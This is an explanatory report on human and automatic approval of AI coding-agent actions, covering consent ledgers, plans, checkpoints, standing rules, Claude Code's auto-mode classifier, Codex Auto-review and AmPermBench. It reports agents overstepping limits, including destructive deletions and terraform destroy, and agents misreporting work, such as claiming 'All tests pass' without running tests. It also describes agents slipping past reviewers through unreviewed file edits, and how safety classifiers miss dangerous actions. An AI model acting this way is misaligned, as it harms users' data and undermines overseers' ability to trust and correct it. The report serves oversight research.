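The researchers compared four approval screens in an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each participant judged six harmless and six harmful requests, which gave 960 decisions. The first screen showed a short description, and the second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence.

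| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| With restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
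| Consent ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the fall in harmful approvals accompanied the extra information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment for task type and length and for differences between people and scenarios, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the full log. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have made no difference or slightly increased unsafe approvals. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

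Participants took about five seconds less per decision with the ledger than with the log, but about twice as long as with the short description. With the ledger, they refused 17 of the 120 harmless requests, compared with 10 with the short description. At these rates, replacing the short description with the ledger in the earlier example of 11 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests would prevent about 3.4 harmful actions. It would also cause about 58 more refusals of harmless requests and, at the median times, add 4.7 hours of reading. That would be worthwhile for requests that could destroy a database, but probably not for every routine command.

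A single statement of the consequence didn't help with every kind of harm. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the ledger. The researchers suggest that one sentence may compress such a history too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

The experiment's harmful cases came from manipulated agents, so it didn't test sincere mistakes, which may leave no evidence in the agent's actions. In the experiment, the agent had created the forbidden file itself, so its actions contained the clue. In the build cache case, the agent had never opened the sensor readings, so a record of its actions would contain nothing about them. The most useful thing a monitor could report is that the folder's contents are unknown.

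Participants also saw only correct statements of the consequence, and the researchers want a further study to test whether people notice summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When the researchers removed its comparison with the user's restriction, it detected only 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. General warnings about sensitive actions therefore worked much less well than checking actions against the restriction the user had stated.

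### The build cache request in fixed fields

A structured version of the request to delete `build_cache` might look like this. The last column shows where each entry comes from.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | `rm -rf build_cache`: permanent deletion, without the trash | Harness, from the tool call and a fixed rule for `rm` |
| Target | The folder `build_cache` inside the current project | Harness, from the command and the shell's current folder |
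| Scope | 60 GB, including 14 GB of files that the build did not create | Harness, from a list of the contents and the build program's records |
| Data leaving the computer | None | Harness, from a fixed rule for `rm` |
| Original request | "Free up some disk space." The user named no folder and set no restriction | Harness, from the session record |
| Reason for this action | "The folder is a build cache" | Agent |
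| How to undo it | "The next build will recreate it"; no saved copy found in the project | Agent for the first part, harness for the second |
| Evidence | The agent has not listed the folder or opened any file in it | Harness, from the record of tool calls |
| Unknown | Whether another copy of the 14 GB exists, and whether anybody needs it | Harness, from the checks it could not make |

Only the agent can explain why it chose this folder, so the harness has to quote that reason as a claim. The agent's promise that the next build will recreate the folder is also a claim, but the harness can partly check it. The build program can recreate only the files it made, and it did not make 14 gigabytes of the folder. With both facts on the same screen, the researcher could see that the promise was false for those 14 gigabytes.

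The scope field would need more work from the harness than the others. Some build programs keep a record of the files they create, which the harness would have to read. Without such a record, the harness could still show the largest subfolders, their owners and the dates of the latest changes. Seeing a subfolder full of sensor data might remind the researcher of her colleague's readings. The harness would also have to repeat the check just before running the command, since someone could add files while the prompt was open.

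For other commands, the harness would have to mark more fields "unknown". It can apply a fixed rule to `rm`, but it can't determine from `python3 setup.py` whether the script will send data over the network, so it should enter "unknown" in that field. If a sandbox blocks the network for this command, the harness can accurately enter "none" without analyzing the script.

Some judgements, such as whether an email is tactful, don't fit in a field. The harness can list the recipient, the attachments and the exact text, but the person has to judge the tone.

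### A form filled in by a mistaken agent

If the agent filled in the whole form, it would probably write, "Scope: intermediate files only. Reversible: yes, by building again. Unknown: nothing." All three entries depend on its belief that the folder holds only intermediate files. If that belief is false, all three are false, and the form repeats the agent's mistake in a tidier format. The form may also be more convincing than the original sentence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected that the green ticks in their display had a similar effect.

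Making the agent fill in the fields may still help, because having to state the scope might lead it to list the folder's contents before answering. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, asking a model to look for bugs made it less confident about failed code, so a specific question can sometimes expose a problem that a general one misses. The ledger study provides no evidence either way, because its fields came from the monitor. But an agent can also answer "intermediate files only" without checking, and that answer will look the same as one it has checked.

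The harness can require a recorded tool call as support for each factual entry and display "not checked" where the agent gives none. This would catch an agent that never opened the folder, but not one that listed the contents of the wrong folder, unless the harness also compared the folder in the record with the one in the command.

The harness's own checks can also fail if they test the wrong thing. Before Claude Cowork deleted the 110 legal documents, a harness that compared only file names would have reported that every document had a copy, giving the user more reason to approve the deletion. Comparing the files' contents would have revealed the problem.

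Marking a consequence as unknown can also hold up harmless work. When part of the event record was missing in the ledger's technical test, blocking every action with an "unknown" verdict reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed to 76.7%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore suggests passing such cases to the person and stating what evidence is missing. In the build cache case, the researcher could then ask her colleague whether another copy of the 14 gigabytes exists.

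## Approving plans, checkpoints and standing rules instead of single actions

Even a request with well-chosen fields reaches the researcher late, after the agent has decided to delete `build_cache` and while she is busy with something else. She could instead approve a plan before the agent starts, check its work at a few points, or write rules in advance for whole kinds of action. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* already set controls beforehand, plan together with the agent, watch it work and review the results.

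Deciding earlier means fewer interruptions, but it gives the approver less information. When she writes a standing rule, she knows what she wants to protect but not which task or files will be involved. When she reads a plan, she knows the task, but the agent may not have examined the files yet. At a checkpoint, she can inspect results. She sees the exact command only when the agent requests approval for a single action.

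### Plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of single permission requests, and suggests that users examine plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan usually arrives before the user has turned to other work, and it describes in ordinary language a task the user has just set. Someone who asked an agent to free up disk space can tell that "delete last year's results" is a misunderstanding without knowing any shell commands.

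But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose that readers object to each step of a plan as rarely as to a single command, 3% of the time, and that their objections are independent. They would then reject a plan of *n* steps with probability

1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which is 17% for six steps and 39% for 16. Rejecting a plan can also be a way of revising it. Nothing has run yet, so a user who would prefer a different method loses little by sending the plan back. The 39% may therefore include many plans that were safe, and it doesn't show how many flawed plans users accepted.

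In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 participants six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, with a simulated assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. The assistant's plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, some could do both and some neither.

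Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones almost as often as the correct ones. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% trusted a flawed plan to produce the right outcome, compared with 81% to 97% for a correct plan. One flawed plan put two requested currency transactions into a single step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained this limit, but even participants who could edit the plan got a correct result only 10% to 13% of the time.

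Editing also made good plans worse. The three correct plans scored 5.0 on the researchers' five-point quality scale before participants edited them and averaged 4.3 to 4.8 afterward. A high rate of revision is therefore weak evidence that people are removing dangers.

A correct plan can still lead to a wrong action. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Of the participants who had to accept its actions, 3% to 6% got a correct result, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could correct them. Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan, because the assistant made it later, while carrying out the plan.

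The experiment has limits besides the age of the model. The flawed plans all belonged to tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the two sets of tasks differed in more than the quality of their plans. He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted a plan, not whether they would let an agent carry it out on their own accounts.

### How far agents depart from their plans

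Approving a plan protects the user only as far as the agent follows it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found both a stated plan and a record of actions in 2,646 of them. They sorted planned steps and actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

divergence = 1 − *m* / *n*,

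where *n* is the number of planned steps and *m* is the largest number of them that appear in the record in the planned order. If an agent plans to read, write and run a test, but runs the test before writing, only two of the three steps match in order, so the divergence is one third.

The average divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Agents planned a median of six steps but took a median of 59 actions, so a person who approves such a plan has seen no description of most of the commands that will follow.

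Departing from a plan can be sensible, for example when a file turns out not to exist. In these sessions, departures did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). The plans also included remarks the agent made while working, such as "next, I'll run the tests", so the figures don't measure departures from plans that users had approved.

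The measure leaves out the target of an action, which matters most to someone worried about deletions. If an agent planned to delete temporary files but deleted a dataset instead, the planned and actual actions would both count as running a command, so the divergence would be zero.

The agent's final report is a poor way to find out whether it departed from the approved plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the more an agent's actions diverged from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions. On average, reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A user who approved a plan and then read the report could easily conclude that the agent had followed the plan when it hadn't.

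### Checkpoints

Checking during the work gives a person better evidence than a plan does, because they can see what the agent has done. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use three existing agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action it had carried out. In one case the agent listed "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A person reading the plan could not have caught this error, and a permission prompt with the same words would have looked correct.

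When the final result was wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning and searched for the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the later steps. Zhou and colleagues built a model of this process that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that the first error occurs at the *k*th step after the last check is

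*p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*).

A later check leaves more steps to search and redo if something has gone wrong, while an earlier one takes time even if everything is right. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next checkpoint after each step.

In an experiment with 48 participants, a simulated agent filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's checkpoints reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because participants had fewer steps to consider.

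The model includes only time, and its checkpoints come after the steps they cover. Checking afterwards works for a shopping cart, where the agent can replace a wrong item. But if the researcher checked just after the agent deleted `build_cache`, she could only find out what she had lost. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some errors are irreversible and suggest studying compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. They didn't compare their checkpoints with approval of every action, so the results don't show which catches more harm.

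Compulsory checks before irreversible commands might not interrupt people often. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in the coding sessions (0.3%) matched patterns for such commands, including recursive deletions and hard resets. That is about one for every five sessions. The patterns would miss a script that deletes files, so the true number may be higher.

The information a person sees at a checkpoint matters as much as the checkpoint's timing. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the record showed only searches through the test files and no command that ran the tests. If a checkpoint displayed only the agent's summary, the user would approve the next step wrongly believing that the tests had passed.

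Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. If that holds generally, changing when people give approval mainly reduces the number of harmful requests that reach them, and does less to help them recognise the ones that remain.

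### Standing rules

A standing rule can settle a decision before the agent has written any description. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether people without a professional software background protect themselves better by writing such rules. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, travelling to the airport and organising a trip. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the user's requests and seven that went beyond them, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

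One group approved or denied each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Members of the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five of the necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

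| | Approval of every action | Model decides first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 97 of 245 (39.6%) |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

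After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. Rules led to fewer prompts but did not reliably save time, although over a longer period they might save more time than they take to write.

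The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, they reviewed 199 overreaching actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so participants had individually approved about 90% of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

This group's much higher approval rate for the actions it saw is harder to explain. People inclined to refuse may have written "never" rules, leaving fewer refusals at the prompts. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the count of blocked actions includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Recruitment may also matter, since Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group. Among participants recruited before that change, however, the gap was 25.0 points, with 16 people in the rules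 group.

Participants also approved kinds of actions they had earlier said they did not want. In 56 cases where an "ask" rule led to a prompt, the participant had said before the task, when asked about a similar example, that the assistant should never do such a thing. Participants approved 24 of these. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, because overreach isn't always harmful. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome.

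Setting all four categories to "never" would have stopped all 7 overreaching actions but also 6 of the 11 necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. For private information, "never" would have blocked 2 overreaching actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", and they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient and asks about new recipients.

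The descriptions in this experiment were accurate and gave the relevant recipient, amount or data, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of mistaken descriptions. The results do show that an "ask" rule leaves the user exposed to a mistaken description, because it leads to the same kind of prompt as before.

Rules written in everyday language also require a way to decide which actions they cover. Yan built a program that uses a model to sort tools into categories by their names, descriptions and expected inputs. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Each tool keeps the same label for every call, as with the Model Context Protocol's hints. The experiment itself used categories that Yan had checked by hand.

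Users of coding agents may instead allow too much. Many Claude Code users have written broad rules that approve commands in advance, and these rules remove the prompts for destructive commands as well as harmless ones.

### Which mistakes each moment can catch

Some mistaken descriptions can be detected earlier than others. The table below assumes that the person pays attention and sees relevant evidence as well as the agent's description.

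| Mistake | Rule in advance | Plan | Checkpoint before a risky step | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the request | Only if it leads to a forbidden kind of action | Good chance, because the user knows what she asked for | Good chance, if the results so far show the wrong goal | Possible, but one command may reveal little of the goal |
| Wrong target or scope | A ban works whatever the agent believes | Poor chance if nobody has examined the target | Good chance, if the agent has already found the target and the user sees its contents | Good chance, if the request shows everything affected |
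| Wrong belief about an earlier step | Only if a ban covers the next step | None, because that step has not happened | Good chance, if the user sees the earlier result | Poor chance unless the request includes that result |
| Wrong belief about recovery | A rule can require a backup first | The user can add a backup to the plan | The user can test the backup | The user can refuse until someone has tested a backup |

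Grigorev's course platform shows why a sound plan is not enough. A plan to remove the duplicate resources would have been correct at first, because the agent replaced the state file only later. A checkpoint before `terraform destroy` ran could have shown him the new list of resources. A standing rule against the command would also have saved the platform, even if the agent still believed it was removing duplicates.

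Before Claude Cowork deleted the 110 legal documents, a plan to copy them and delete the originals would have given the user no reason for concern. A checkpoint would have been useful between the two steps, when the user could have opened one of the copies and found it empty.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends both a plan preview before consequential work begins and confirmation of individual steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. The approved plan can help the user judge later requests if the harness keeps it and shows it beside them. For example, the researcher might approve a plan to "delete only files that the build can recreate". If the harness then showed that condition beside the request to delete `build_cache`, along with the 14 gigabytes the build did not create, she could see that the deletion would break the plan.

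## Automatic reviewers in place of the person

Plans, checkpoints and "ask" rules all depend on a person reading what the screen shows. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's similar Auto-review feature hand most approval decisions to a second model. Repeated prompts don't fatigue that model, but it has less information than the researcher about why her files matter.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, each tool call goes through these steps until one of them settles the matter:

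1. The user's own rules allow the call, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules that would permit almost any command, such as one that allows everything run through Python.
2. Calls that only read, and edits to files in the working directory, go ahead with a few exceptions, such as changes to protected files.
3. A model called the classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands.

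Claude Code would send the command `rm -rf build_cache` to the classifier, along with the researcher's messages, the agent's other tool calls (except read-only lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also runs `git status` and reports to the classifier whether the project has uncommitted changes. It withholds the agent's messages, the descriptions attached to tool calls, and the results of those calls. The classifier would therefore receive "Free up some disk space" and the command, but not the agent's promise that the next build will recreate the folder.

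Anthropic's engineers withhold the agent's prose from the classifier because it could sway the decision, and tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the engineers included both, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised. When they withheld the user's messages as well as the prose and results, leaving only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it, because it doesn't receive the tool results.

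The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. In both stages it applies a list of things to block, a list of exceptions, and instructions for judging what the user has authorised.

By default, the classifier blocks `terraform destroy`, the command that removed Grigorev's course platform. The rules are less clear about deleting `build_cache`. They block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, but they allow ordinary file operations in the working directory. The decision may depend on whether the classifier judges that a build can restore the folder, and the folder's name suggests it can. The git check might not help, because projects usually configure git to ignore build folders, and `git status`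 normally leaves out ignored files.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to continue. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. They can also clear many blocks in conversation, but only by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history unless the user names the branch. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

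Claude Code used to end the run when nobody was there to ask about a blocked action. It now skips the action and lets the agent continue.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier enforces these even if its other rules would allow the action, but it has to find them in the session record each time. If compaction removes the message, the limit may be lost. Summer Yue said this happened to her instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee set a rule forbidding the action.

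### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that handles requests Codex would otherwise send to the person, mainly requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer doesn't examine what the agent does inside the sandbox, so it normally wouldn't see the deletion of `build_cache`.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network access and outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox and other calls that need approval |
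| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Shown |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Withheld | Shown |
| Checks of the environment | Claude Code supplies some facts, such as git status | The reviewer can make read-only checks but rarely does |
| After repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session: prompts resume | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews: the agent's turn ends |
| If the user overrides a block | The agent may retry the action | The agent may retry once, and the reviewer can refuse again |

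The Codex reviewer receives tool results, so it can detect when a folder listing contradicts the agent's account. But it also receives that account, so a confidently stated mistake could influence it as it might influence a person. Neither reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely a person is needed when an automatic reviewer handles approvals. Out of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, all of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. It approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

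### Error rates reported by the companies

Anthropic published these results for the classifier in March 2026:

| Test set | Actions | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

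The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for sincere mistakes, but it is based on only 52 cases. If it represents nine misses, a 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

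In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated that as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. This doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, because the two companies used different cases. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI counted requests as harmless if people had approved them, which is a weak standard if those people were approving by habit.

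### Serious harm in real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic compared the two kinds of approval in actual use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

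At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work, so the users had more to lose than the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including six that did serious harm, and the system flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe.

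People also chose their mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto. He leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions offer more chances to damage a production system, regardless of who reviews the commands. There could also be an opposite bias, because auto mode sessions can run longer and give the agent more opportunities to do harm.

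Part of the difference may come from users' broad rules allowing shell commands, which auto mode ignores. Some harm in manual sessions could therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed.

The grading adds another uncertainty. If the grading model misses the same dangers as the classifier, it will undercount harm in auto mode sessions in particular. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded or how often people agreed with the grades.

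The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that auto mode is not much more dangerous than manual approval. It can't show that switching would cut serious harm by more than half for a given user. To measure that, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and have people check a sample of the grades without knowing which mode each session used.

### AmPermBench

The first independent test of auto mode produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The goal was always clear, but many requests were vague about which items the user meant, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Other people's items had similar names. A fixed policy defined which items each request authorised.

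Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The edits show that an agent can get around a reviewer without intending to. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed what was stored. Auto mode allows such edits because version control makes them reviewable, but reviewing them later doesn't prevent damage if the file controls a running system. Ji and colleagues put these files inside the project in their test environment, so edits may be a smaller problem elsewhere. Anthropic's November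 documentation still exempts most edits in the working directory from review.

The classifier also missed most of the unsafe actions it did review. It seemed better at detecting commands with many targets than commands with one wrong target, although differences between the tasks explain part of this pattern. It was stricter when the request concerned a production system, but this affected safe actions more than unsafe ones. The share of safe actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the share of unsafe actions allowed fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

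With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when nothing reviewed its actions. The difference is about four tasks and could be due to chance, since each setup was run only once.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. It used four artificial kinds of task and the April 2026 version of the classifier. A Claude model judged whether each action was safe, and it agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 cases. The test shows that auto mode can fail badly on vague requests, but it doesn't measure how often users make such requests.

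A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often agents overstep on vague requests. A follow-up by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with approvals switched off. When the agents acted on 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, they changed the wrong thing or did too much in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. They were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be far-reaching.

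### The case for replacing the person

The best argument for an automatic reviewer is that it checks the five-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer's block rate stayed flat through long sessions while the testers' rate fell. Anthropic also describes an incident in which an agent, late in a long session, tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a tired person might have approved them.

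An automatic reviewer can also judge an action without seeing the agent's description of it, which a person at an approval prompt has usually read before deciding.

Many users bypass permission prompts, so without an automatic reviewer their agents' actions would go unreviewed. For these users, a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions would still stop the rest. Anthropic accepts that for someone who carefully checks every action, the same reviewer is arguably worse than what they do now.

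### The case against

An automatic reviewer can hold the same false belief as the agent even if it reads none of the agent's prose. For example, the folder name `build_cache` could mislead both. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a command that normally removes files created by a build. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the build folder, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which of these it will delete.

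They tested this with 102 tasks in which a project's tool destroyed a protected file, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With six existing safeguards, including auto mode running on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. A reviewer given the command's observed effects reduced this to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. More careful review by the other safeguards wouldn't have closed that gap, because they lacked evidence of those effects.

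Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that risky actions may get through when Claude lacks context about the user's environment. A person may lack that context too, but the researcher could remember that a colleague saved data in her project. A second model is also more likely than a person to repeat the first model's mistakes, judging by the overlap in errors that Shi and colleagues measured.

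The reviewer also lacks information about what the user values. The position paper *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can check whether an action stays within a budget or a list of permitted files, but can only estimate whether the action is what the user wanted. The paper suggests telling the user that approval rests on an estimate, and how confident the system is. The misses that Anthropic examined fit this analysis, because in most of them the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which gives users fewer chances to say what they want.

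Finally, users may stop watching their agents. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A manager at Garner Health says that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

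These customers see this as a benefit, and their accounts don't show that more harm followed. Total harm can still rise, though, even when each action is safer. If a reviewer halves the number of harmful actions per hour and people let agents run for three times as many hours, the total rises by half. The agents would also complete more work, so the harm per finished task might still fall. But a user who is asleep can't interrupt an agent that has started deleting the wrong files.

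### What people still review themselves

The companies that sell automatic review don't recommend it for everything. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to a well-designed sandbox and monitoring. Vorwerck's customers also limit what they leave to automatic review. Zhou reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, engineers at Nuro forbid recursive deletions, and the Garner Health manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

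This advice matters more as automatic review becomes the default. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety figures it published in August come only from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for apps where people do other kinds of work. By late November, auto mode was also the default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Automated runs now start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and calls that need approval fail if nothing has been set up to approve them.

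A user can also keep auto mode and add an "ask" rule for `rm`. The request to delete `build_cache` would then come back to the researcher, along with the agent's description of it.

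## Previews, staged changes and undo

If a harness asks the researcher about deleting `build_cache`, she has to predict what the command will do. The harness could instead run the command somewhere harmless, show her the effect, and make it permanent only after she agrees. *GoEX* (2024) proposed an early, related approach, in which people judge the outcome of an agent's actions afterwards and rely on undo and on limits to the damage.

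In Wu and colleagues' tests with destructive steps hidden inside project tools, one reviewer saw what each command did when run in an isolated container. When a model instead predicted the effects by reading the files the command referred to, even fewer dangerous tasks ended in harm (3.9% instead of 7.8%). But the reviewer then blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions instead of 1.0%, including every harmless tool that came as a compiled program, because the model couldn't read its code.

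### Dry runs, staging, snapshots and compensation

| Technique | What happens | What the reviewer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | A program works out what it would do, without doing it | A forecast of the changes | The program must offer it, and the real run may differ |
| Staged change | The command runs on a separate version of the files | The recorded changes, before they take effect | It covers only what the staging system controls |
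| Snapshot | The system saves the current state, then the command runs | The changes, after they have happened | It restores only what the system saved |
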